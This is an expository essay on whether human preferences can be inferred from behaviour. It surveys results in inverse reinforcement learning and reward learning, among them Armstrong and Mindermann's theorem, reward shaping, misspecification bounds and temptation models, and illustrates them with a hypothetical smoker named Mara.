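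They then build three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, from the policy π. The first combines the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever reward function it receives, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The third negates both the greedy planner and its reward function. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, so the person still does what π does.

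These degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces π, so adding one short instruction to a program for any compatible pair gives a program for π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π. A few lines of code also turn a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the added code ignores the input and runs π. For the greedy pair, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever π does and then takes the action with the highest reward, and the double negation adds two minus signs. If each conversion takes a hundred bits, no compatible pair can be more than two hundred bits shorter than a degenerate one, even if Mara's policy takes a million bits to describe.

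If a planner p and a reward function R together produce Mara's behaviour, then so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. This holds for every pair that fits her behaviour, including the correct one. So even if Occam's razor led a system to what Mara really wants, the exact opposite would fit just as well and be nearly as simple, since it adds only two minus signs. A system that gave the two equal weight would average the two rewards to zero and have no reason to do anything for her, and one that settled on the wrong sign would work against her.

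Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible decomposition, which matches human judgements about when people are being irrational, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible decomposition has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition must include that difference, while the greedy one includes no biases because it implies that nobody ever makes a mistake.

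People also disagree about what is rational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people break the standard rules of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible decomposition of Mara's behaviour would therefore depend on what the person making it considers rational, as well as on Mara herself.

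### The same gap in comparisons

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. It assumes that a person choosing between answers A and B follows this rule:

log-odds of choosing A = β · (v(A) − v(B)) + η

Here v is the value she would give each answer after careful thought, β is how much attention she pays to that value, and η is a default, a leaning towards one answer that is unrelated to its value. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair.

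Suppose she chooses A 73 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. She may value A one point more than B, attend fully to the choice (β = 1) and have no default. She may instead value B one point more and have a default of 2 towards A, perhaps because A is longer, since −1 + 2 = 1. Or she may not attend to the choice and have a default of 1 towards A. The second case has the same arithmetic as the struggling quitter, and the third has the same arithmetic as the woman with no preferences.

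For any values and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults fits the data exactly. More comparisons or a larger reward model can't help, because every such combination makes the observed choices equally probable. A researcher can learn about v from the choices only by restricting the defaults or the attention. If all defaults are zero, for instance, the choices show which answer in each pair she values more, but not by how much.

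### Does the programming language matter?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in some languages, such as one in which the single character 0 stands for the correct account of Mara and every other account takes millions of characters. That language gives the right answer only because its designer already knew what Mara wanted. They limit the result to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or reversing a sign, as ordinary languages can.

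Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. A measure that also counts running time might penalise the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every available action, but not the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude the pair whose reward is zero, and limiting only that of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a designer could get round this requirement by using one of the pairs in some states and another in the rest.

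Shah is more cautious in his introduction to Armstrong's informal version of the argument. He notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models, though he thinks it suggests that those methods would fail too.

### Could the sensible account be the shortest?

A critic can accept an ordinary language and still doubt the conjecture that sensible decompositions are complex. The shortest program for a chess engine's moves is probably a rule for scoring positions together with a search for high scores, rather than a list of what it does in every position. The rule is a reward function and the search is a planner. If the shortest program for Mara's policy π also has those two parts, the sensible pair would be slightly shorter than any degenerate pair, because every degenerate pair contains a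 program for π, and the shortest such program already contains the sensible pair.

The sensible pair contains information about biases that the policy lacks, but this also doesn't show that the pair takes longer to describe. The laws of physics, together with the starting state of the universe, contain information about what would have happened if things had begun differently, yet they may still be the shortest description of what did happen.

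I would not count the conjecture as established, then.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that there is no simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, citing the long and unsuccessful search for one by philosophers and economists. That is some evidence, but a simple answer can also take a long time to find. Whether wanting and planning happen in separate parts of the human brain is an empirical question, and there is no particular reason evolution would have separated them.

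This objection does not rule out the reversed pair. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, the reversed pair is only a few characters longer. Under the weighting by 2 to the power −K, ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely, while one extra bit would make it only half as likely. Whether the system helped Mara or harmed her could then depend on how many bits a minus sign takes, which varies with the language.

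A physicist could do the same by reversing the sign of some quantity throughout a theory and reversing it back wherever the theory makes a prediction. This causes no problem in physics, because physicists use the whole theory and the signs cancel. But a preference learner takes the reward function out of the pair and optimises it separately, so the signs no longer cancel.

### How people manage to read each other

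Mara's friends would dismiss the self-saboteur at once, and most of them would probably agree about what she wants. Shah finds it puzzling that people do this so easily. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people similar machinery for empathy, which makes one way of interpreting others feel like plain fact. A commenter on Shah's essay adds that people may use their own brains to simulate others, whose brains are similar. That would explain why they have more trouble inferring the goals of someone whose brain works unusually.

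Armstrong concludes that a preference is an interpretation of a person that other people find natural, not an objective fact about that person. He writes that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly, still conclude that they are fully rational, and "not be wrong."

A commenter, Veedrac, disagrees and compares preferences to temperature. A scale can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones, and neither choice is simpler, but there is still a fact about which of two things is hotter. Veedrac argues that the sign of a reward function may likewise be arbitrary, but that people really do like some things more than others, because liking and suffering are states with their own character.

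If Veedrac is right, Mara has real preferences, but an observer would have to learn them from something other than her behaviour. Looking inside her head may not be enough either without further assumptions. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Someone who has read the agent's whole program could still think that the switch overrode what it wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wants. Nicotine could have affected Mara in any of these ways.

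### Does the result matter in practice?

The theorem describes an observer who sees a whole policy. Real observers see much less, which leaves even more decompositions possible, but they also make assumptions about how people plan. The engineers behind Google Maps assumed that drivers mostly choose routes they like, and their system worked. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) acknowledges the theorem and avoids its limitation by collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known.

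In practice, designers may make such assumptions without noticing. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains a network to detect clickbait, which he roughly defines as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see. Programmers rely on their own sense of what readers want when they pick the first examples, label the doubtful ones, and correct the network's mistakes. This often works because programmers and readers are alike. It may fail where they differ, or where the system meets content unlike anything the programmers judged. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* similarly argues that programmers who fix an error in such a system are often adding their own preferences to it.

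One commenter on the clickbait essay thinks that a system making two weak assumptions, that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at pursuing them, would infer values that are wrong but resemble the real ones. Armstrong expects that the system would end up with meaningless values, and neither of them proposed a test.

### Kosoy's criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents, makes a precise proposal of this kind in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. On Kosoy's view, a goal explains a person's behaviour well if it is simple to state and few random ways of acting would achieve it as well as the person does. "Win at chess" explains a grandmaster's moves well because it is a simple goal and hardly any random way of moving the pieces would win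 as often.

One version of the proposal measures how far a policy π is that of an agent with a goal:

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log (1 / Pr(E(U | π′, M) ≥ E(U | π, M))) − K(U, M) ]

U is a candidate utility function, and M is the agent's beliefs about the world. E(U | π, M) is the expected utility of the policy π given those beliefs. Pr is the probability that a random policy π′ would do at least as well, where simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach. If the beliefs are known, each candidate U gets a score of log (1 / Pr) − K(U), and the best candidates have the highest scores.

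Suppose Mara's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a utility function's score is −log₂ of the fraction of random policies that do at least as well as hers by that function, minus the function's description length in bits. A utility function that is zero everywhere scores about zero, because every random policy does as well as hers and the function takes almost no bits to describe. One that rewards whatever she does also scores about zero, because only a copy of her policy does as well, which adds about 1,000 bits, but describing the function means describing her policy, which subtracts about 1,000. The negative of that function scores about −1,000, because every random policy does at least as well as hers and the description is just as long. A 50-bit goal that only one random policy in 2³⁰⁰ would serve as well scores 250.

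The criterion also separates a reward function from its opposite, since someone who does unusually well by one does unusually badly by the other. It can do this because it assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out planners that try to fail. This assumption is weak, but it does not come from people's behaviour, so Kosoy's proposal is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

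To infer a utility function when the beliefs are known, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a slightly different formula:

g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U, so the complexity of the simplest such policy replaces the probability. The degenerate utility functions again score about zero or below.

Neither formula helps much with addiction. A rough test replaces the random policies with coin flips that determine whether Mara buys on each of ten mornings. By the contented smoker's standard, the coin flips would do as well as she did only if they matched all ten of her choices, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and gives 10 bits. By the struggling quitter's standard, they would only have to keep her out of the shop on at least two mornings, which has a probability of 99 per cent and gives about 0.02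 bits. The contented smoker therefore scores higher unless the exception for sore throats takes nearly ten more bits to describe.

Evidence of Mara's precautions might not change this. Someone who lived as she does but never bought cigarettes would do better by the quitter's standard and wouldn't need to take detours or leave a bank card at home. Under Kosoy's second formula, the precautions therefore add nothing to the case that she wants to quit.

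Kosoy also conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two are equivalent in a certain local sense, but later marked the original version as false. Even a corrected version would apply only to ideal agents. Kosoy expects that a utility function can be inferred more or less perfectly only from an agent that already pursues it perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

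## Assuming a model of how people choose

Every reward function fits Mara's behaviour under some planner, so designers usually choose the planner themselves, most often the softmax. A softmax chooser picks high-scoring options more often than low-scoring ones, which rules out the possibilities that Mara is sabotaging herself or has no preferences. The softmax also has no term for craving, so she can't be a struggling quitter. The designer is left to conclude that she is a contented smoker, but that conclusion depends as much on the choice of planner as on her behaviour.

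The method can be very useful when the assumption is roughly right. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so economists could not learn from past sales how people would respond to a lower one. Instead, they estimated what Danish car owners wanted, assuming they chose sensibly under the existing tax, and computed what the same people would do under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

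### What the softmax leaves open

Even if people do follow the softmax, their behaviour does not determine their rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the total value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward for the action plus the value of whatever follows. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (the discount factor) for each step of delay. The softmax then implies that

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

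Behaviour therefore reveals only differences in value between actions available in the same state. Suppose an observer watches Mara in three states, with two actions in each. There are 3 × 2 = 6 rewards to find. The two choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only one is free, which gives the observer 3 numbers. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| unknown rewards and |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities. This count assumes that the observer already knows β, γ and what each action leads to. If he also had to learn γ and the chances of moving from state to state, he would have 13 more unknowns and no more data.

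The rewards that fit equally well are related by reward shaping, a transformation that Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state s any number h(s), and replace the reward function r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action may lead to. With three states there are three values of h to choose freely, exactly the number that the observer was missing.

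Suppose Mara can walk straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Add 90 to the reward for entering the café and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it by either door. When she chooses at home, the loss of 100 is one step further away than the gain of 90, so it is discounted to 90 and the detour is worth what it was before. Inside the café, both exits lose 100, so her choice between them doesn't change either. She behaves the same under both sets of rewards, even though the new one implies that she strongly likes entering the café and strongly dislikes leaving it.

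Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always construct a shaped reward function by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, without knowing anything else about Mara. If she buys cigarettes 80 per cent of the time, buying gets log 0.8, or −0.22, and not buying gets log 0.2, or −1.61. With β = 1, these rewards make the value of every future state zero, so looking ahead makes no difference and the softmax again gives 80 and 20 per cent. This reward function is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewarded people for doing whatever they do, and fixing the planner does not rule it out.

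Shaping does no harm while the world stays the same, because it leaves the order of all policies unchanged, but it can cause problems when someone uses the learned rewards in new circumstances. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, a system learned to control a four-legged artificial ant from demonstrations, and its learned reward included facts about how the ant moved. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, the system failed completely. A second system, built to separate the reward from the shaping term, found a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation works assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards depend only on the state, which is rarely true of people's choices.

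Economists more often close the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In the three-state example, that fixes three of the six rewards, and the three probabilities determine the rest. A 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero and no later consequences, which is plausible. For Mara, the natural choice is to give the longer street a reward of zero. But if she enjoys that street on a fine day, the estimates of all the other rewards will be wrong, even though they fit her behaviour perfectly.

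Another way to determine rewards is to observe the same person in different environments. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The proof still assumes that the choice model is correct.

### Noise and bias

Suppose Mara buys on 88 per cent of the mornings when she reaches the shop. Taken on its own, that choice has log-odds of log (0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. A designer who assumes β = 1 concludes that buying scores 2 points more than not buying. One who assumes she is twice as rational, with β = 2, concludes that the gap is only 1 point. Both infer that she prefers buying, but they differ on how strongly.

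Now suppose she prefers not buying by 1 point, but seeing the shop adds 3 points to buying. With β = 1 the log-odds are −1 + 3 = 2, so she again buys 88 per cent of the time. The first designer still infers a gap of 2 in favour of buying, and the second a gap of 1. No positive value of β gives the right sign, because β changes only the size of the inferred gap.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out in general which mistakes in the choice model are harmless. They assumed unlimited data, so that any error must come from the choice model. By their weaker standard, a mistake is harmless if the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one. Their stronger standard also requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

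A designer who assumes that people follow the softmax still meets the weaker standard if people actually take the best action most often in every state and take every other action at least occasionally. People can therefore be more careful about some decisions than others. The stronger standard requires people to follow the softmax exactly, though their β may differ from the one the designer assumed. If the designer instead assumes that people always choose the best action, no departure from that assumption is safe under either standard.

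The person struggling to quit fails even the weaker test, because on most mornings she does what she would rather not do. The theorem therefore supports the usual practice for drivers, who mostly take routes they like, but not for people who regularly act against their own preferences. It also doesn't cover answers pooled from people who want different things, because it assumes that all the data reflects a single reward function.

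### How much small errors matter

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, and in the worst case even a nearly correct model can give rewards that are far from correct. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In their first paper, they had shown that the discount factor and the consequences of actions must be exactly right to guarantee the correct optimal policies, but had presumed that small mistakes would do little damage.

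They stated the result using a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and overall scale. The distance is 0 when two reward functions put all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the reward functions are unrelated. They showed that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if there is any error in the discount factor, however small.

The café example shows why. If we now add 9,000 to the reward for entering and subtract 10,000 from the reward for leaving, someone with γ = 0.9 behaves exactly as before, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. But a designer who assumes γ = 0.89 would calculate that the change makes the stop worth 100 points more. A person with the original rewards and a person with the altered ones would behave the same way, so the designer would learn the same reward function for both, and it must be badly wrong about at least one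 of them.

The main weakness of the result is that nobody has feelings that strong about walking in and out of a café. The theorem only requires that one such pair of reward functions exists. Skalse and Abate accept that a designer might avoid the problem by considering only a restricted set of reward functions, although the set must include the true one. They also cite more encouraging experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which errors in the choice model could also produce large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the choice model made the inferred reward more accurate.

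Mistakes about what actions lead to can be as serious as mistakes about how people choose. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land it directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 per step, so the agent's behaviour on this grid can't distinguish them. If the ground were firm and a step to the right always went directly right, the first function would reward that step and the second would punish it.

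The same problem arises when people are mistaken about the world, because they choose according to what they expect to happen. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If Mara thinks that cravings last for years when they fade much sooner, a designer who makes this assumption will explain her reluctance to stop by overestimating how much she loves smoking. Rawat and Rust describe a study that instead assumed a preference, that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

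A further theorem concerns small differences in the behaviour itself, such as errors from estimating it from a limited sample. With β = 1, Mara chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time if she prefers it to coffee by a hundredth of a point, and 49.75 per cent of the time if she prefers coffee by the same amount. Her behaviour is almost identical even though the preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in every choice model where behaviour varies smoothly with rewards. It arises even if the designer considers only reward functions of a fixed size, because shaping can bring a function to that size without affecting behaviour.

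Choices close to an even split can come from a person who hardly cares which option she gets, or from one who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly. A mistake about her preference does little harm only in the first case. A softmax model can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because her choices depend only on the product of β and the gap in value between the options.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

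Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, used a small example to prove that testing which choice model best predicts behaviour can fail to identify the right one.

Suppose there are three contented smokers and six struggling quitters. Two of the contented smokers buy cartons and one buys a packet. Two of the quitters buy packets and four buy nicotine gum. Only contented smokers buy cartons and only quitters buy gum, so only the three packet buyers are in doubt, and two of them are quitters. In Model A, a third of each group buys packets, which is correct. Model B wrongly puts the share among quitters at two thirds, so it predicts purchases less well. If the designer also wrongly assumes that the two groups are equally common, he will conclude from Model A that a packet buyer is equally likely to belong to either group, but from Model B he will correctly conclude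 that the odds are two to one that she is a quitter.

Model B does better because its mistake about packets happens to cancel the designer's mistake about the size of the groups. Such luck can't be relied on when choosing a model, but the example shows that a model can predict people's choices well without correctly inferring their preferences.

Milli also found the same pattern with real people. Participants demonstrated a task to teach a robot its goal. A model that assumed they were teaching predicted their actions better than one that assumed they were simply pursuing the reward, but the robot that used the teaching model inferred the reward less accurately. Milli attributes this to people departing from both models in unknown ways, and to the simpler model being less sensitive to those departures.

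### Comparing decisions instead of outcomes

Choice models also matter when people compare two clips of behaviour, a common way to train robots and game-playing systems. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a case where this looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because its car is still undamaged, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

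Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the value of a state to someone who acts perfectly from then on. Say that a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts in safety, with V = 0, and ends where a crash is unavoidable, with V = −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, with V = −1, pays that 1 and ends in safety, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The probability that a person prefers one clip to another then follows the two-option softmax, with low regret taking the place of a high score.

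When outcomes are uncertain, regret here measures the quality of the decision and leaves out luck. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high sum of rewards, but her regret is positive if buying was a bad bet.

Unlimited comparisons are enough to find the best policies if people compare clips by regret, but may not be enough if they compare clips by the sum of rewards. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, because both sums rise by the same amount. But the agent now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to never reach the goal.

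To see which assumption fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. They kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had understood the rules. Regret predicted the answers better than sums of rewards did, with an average penalty of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would score 0.69. These penalties correspond to giving the actual answer a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Regret helped most when there were few comparisons to learn from. With more, both models led to nearly optimal driving.

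The workers had been told what everything was worth, so this tested how people turn known rewards into answers, but not how they would answer when the rewards are their own. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. Someone who has never heard of nicotine patches can't watch a clip of her own morning and judge how much better it would have been with one.

Using the wrong one of these two models is sometimes harmless. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which is mainly about training annotators to answer as a chosen model predicts, cites a proof for the case where people answer by regret but the designer assumes they compare sums of rewards. The designer then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, instead of the reward itself. This leads to good behaviour in the original setting, which may explain why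 the standard method works as well as it does. But what the designer learns is a shaped version of the true reward, so it may fail when the setting changes.

### Temptation and menus

None of these models can represent the struggling quitter. Milli studies one that can, which Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001. In this model, people first choose a menu, meaning a set of options to face later, and then choose an option from it. They face temptation only when making the second choice.

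Each option x has a commitment score c(x), which measures how much the person wants it when she is not tempted, and a temptation score t(x). Faced with a menu, she takes the option with the highest total, c(x) + t(x). When she chooses between menus beforehand, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where each maximum runs over the options in A. The second term is the cost of having the most tempting option within reach, and she pays it even if she resists.

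Mara's two streets correspond to two menus. On the short street she can buy cigarettes or nothing, and on the longer one buying nothing is the only option. The table gives three versions of her, with both scores for buying nothing set to 0.

| Version of Mara | c (cigarettes) | t (cigarettes) | At the shop | Value of cigarettes only | Value of both | Value of nothing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
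| Contented | 2 | 0 | Buys | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tempted, gives in | −1 | 3 | Buys | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tempted, resists | −1 | 0.5 | Doesn't buy | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first two act identically at the shop, where cigarettes have a total score of 2 for both. At the corner, the contented Mara takes the short street, because its menu is worth 2 to her and the longer street's is worth 0. The one who gives in takes the longer street, because its menu is worth 0 to her and the short street's is worth −1. The third would also take the longer street, to spare herself the effort of resisting.

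Milli proved that choices from menus can never reveal the commitment scores. An observer can fit any record of purchases with any commitment scores, even ones that reverse the true order, by choosing temptation scores that make the totals match the purchases. The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, except that here evidence beyond purchases can help, because the model specifies what a choice between menus means. For any two options, the observer only needs to ask how the person ranks three menus, one with the first option, one with the second and one with both. The three versions of Mara each rank these menus differently, as the table shows.

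Ten options make 1,023 menus, which would be impractical to ask about one by one. An observer needs to rank at most 55 kinds of menu, because a menu's value depends only on its most tempting option and the option with the highest total. For n options, the number of questions grows roughly as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

Mara's detour is therefore evidence about what she wants, which it was not under Kosoy's second formula. The evidence is weak, because she may prefer the longer street for other reasons, such as its trees. The model also predicts that someone tempted in this way would take the longer street every morning, but Mara takes it on two mornings in ten. The craving may have already begun when she leaves home. If so, temptation also affects her choice of street, and the observer should have asked her the evening before.

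The model also assumes that what Mara wants in advance is her real preference and that what she wants at the shop is interference. Someone who believes that people appreciate pleasures only in the moment, the view that Bernheim and Rangel could not rule out, would reject that assumption. No choice between menus could show that it is correct.

### Time, risk and learning

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts to model other known quirks of human choice. Most systems assume that people discount the future by the same factor, γ, at every step, but psychological experiments suggest that the discount is steep at first and then flattens. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. No single value of γ produces both choices. A system that allows for the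 flattening can attribute the reversal to timing, which could explain why Mara plans in the evening to stop and buys in the morning. Other systems allow for people's dislike of risk, so they don't conclude that someone who turns down a fair bet places little value on the prize.

A designer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed that this mistake can have catastrophic consequences. If Mara doesn't know that her doctor can prescribe something for cravings, a system that lists that prescription among her options will conclude that she turned it down.

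Nearly all these models also assume that people already know what they like. A newcomer who tries five cafés once each is finding out which she likes, so her visits don't show that she likes them equally. Rawat and Rust explain that a model of such a person has to include her current beliefs about each option and update them after every visit. Her first visit to a café may then reflect curiosity, while her tenth is much better evidence that she likes it. But the observer has to assume what she believed at the start and how fast she learns. A few failed attempts to stop smoking could likewise be experiments from which Mara is learning how bad the cravings are.

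Some researchers have tried to learn the choice model from data instead of specifying it by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate cite, learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

### Changing the situation

A designer can test some assumptions about bias by changing the conditions under which people choose. In the example where Mara buys cigarettes on 88 per cent of her visits to the shop, the shopkeeper might move them from an open display to a closed drawer. If she then buys on only 27 per cent of visits, the log-odds of buying have dropped from 2 to −1. That is what would happen if the display had been adding 3 to the log-odds and her own preference contributed −1, which could not have been learned by watching her choose only when the cigarettes were on display.

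A designer who trusts the softmax can still fit both figures by treating cigarettes from a display and cigarettes from a drawer as different goods, like "an apple" and "the last apple". He would then conclude that she likes cigarettes from the display and dislikes those from the drawer. To count the fall as evidence of a bias, he has to assume that closing the drawer changed how strongly she was tempted but not what she wants.

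## Adding constraints until only preferences fit

The assumption about Mara and the closed drawer is one of many that a designer might add. In his 2020 essay *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes adding such assumptions until the understanding of preference is "so rich that only something that is clearly a 'preference' can fit". He calls them structural assumptions and compares the result to what philosophers call a thick concept, one with a lot of descriptive content. "Cruel" is thicker than "bad" because it describes an act in much more detail.

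### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy, which is what it would do in every situation. White-box knowledge covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour, including how its parts connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". The three are like being able to run a program without seeing its code, read the code with every name replaced by random letters, and read the code with its original names.

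Knowing everything about a person's behaviour doesn't tell us the algorithm behind it, and knowing the algorithm doesn't tell us how to label it. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because a program can include calculations that don't affect its output. Armstrong thinks favouring simple explanations works well for getting from behaviour to the algorithm, but fails for getting from the algorithm to the labels. People already have labels for each other, so when a speaker freezes on a stage, the audience assumes she is afraid.

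### Why the labels do not follow from the algorithm

Suppose part of Mara's algorithm stores two numbers, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplies them, and sends her to the shop if the result is above 0.3. An observer might label 0.8 as her estimate of the chance that the shop is open and 0.5 as how much she wants a cigarette. He could also swap the labels, so that she thinks the shop is open half the time and wants a cigarette more. The algorithm is the same under both labelings, and the product is still 0.4.

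An observer is just as free to choose the boundaries between parts. They can draw the "action selector" around nearly the whole algorithm, so that "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass observations into it. This is almost the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. If "preferences" includes everything instead, the result is their greedy planner. Armstrong argues that such labellings are simpler because nobody has to specify those boundaries.

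As with the chess engine, sensible parts may make a description shorter. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a hockey match. When the teams switch ends between periods, a description that lists each team's goal separately needs only one change. Armstrong stood by his conjecture but agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically.

Even with fixed boundaries, ten parts and three labels allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible labellings. But if each constraint excluded half of the labellings left by the others, sixteen constraints would leave about one. Armstrong expects the number of plausible labellings to fall sharply in this way as constraints accumulate. The remaining labelling will be correct only if all the constraints are true.

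### How the parts connect

Armstrong's weakest constraint is that new knowledge must change beliefs and preferences, which must in turn change the action selector. This excludes random labels, such as his example of a module labelled "Tuna". It doesn't exclude the swapped labels, because both of Mara's numbers feed into the same multiplication. Nor does it exclude the pipes, because observations flow through them to the action selector.

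A strict version, which requires a preference to affect what a person does, would exclude some genuine preferences. For example, a man may hope that his neighbour's business fails, but do nothing about it and tell nobody.

### Preferences change more slowly than beliefs

Armstrong's next constraint, that observations change preferences less than beliefs, can undo the swap. If Mara sees a "closed" sign, the 0.8 drops to 0 at once, and it recovers when the sign comes down. The 0.5 stays the same for months. The 0.8 is therefore the belief. The constraint also excludes a "preferences" module that only passes on observations, because its contents change with every observation. Armstrong suggests measuring how much information from observations ends up in each module.

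In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a similar contrast. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations, have fixed tastes, and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. A neural network compares each pedestrian's long-run habits with her recent trips. If she often went to a café and has stopped going, the network can infer that she thinks it has closed. When the researchers replaced her inferred tastes with a liking for another kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to that activity. But they trained the network on the true beliefs and tastes from the simulation, and they don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough. Real people's tastes change, so someone who stops going to a café may no longer like it, even if she knows it is open.

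Many beliefs change slowly too. If Mara thinks cravings last for years, she may keep thinking so for as long as she smokes. And some preferences, such as wanting to eat, change within hours. Armstrong notes that a person who eats when hungry might have either a desire that comes and goes or a permanent preference for eating when hungry. The second description satisfies the constraint, but almost anything could be redescribed to satisfy it in the same way. "Wanting a cigarette whenever the shop seems to be open" is also permanent, and it includes a belief about whether the shop is open.

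The constraint also gets sudden conversions wrong. Suppose Mara's father shows her a scan of his lungs, and from that evening she has no wish to smoke. A system that relied on speed would classify the change as a new belief and conclude that she still wants cigarettes as much as before. To handle such cases, Armstrong adds the constraint that sudden changes in preference come with large personal crises. This would count Mara's conversion as a change in preference, but not that of a smoker who suddenly loses interest without a crisis. It would also count a vow that somebody makes in a panic and forgets within a week.

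### Known biases count as biases

Designers can also tell the system explicitly that certain patterns are errors. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant high number leads people to offer more for a product, as in the experiment with social security numbers. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong asks why almost everyone calls this a bias, when it could be a preference for paying prices close to the last number one heard.

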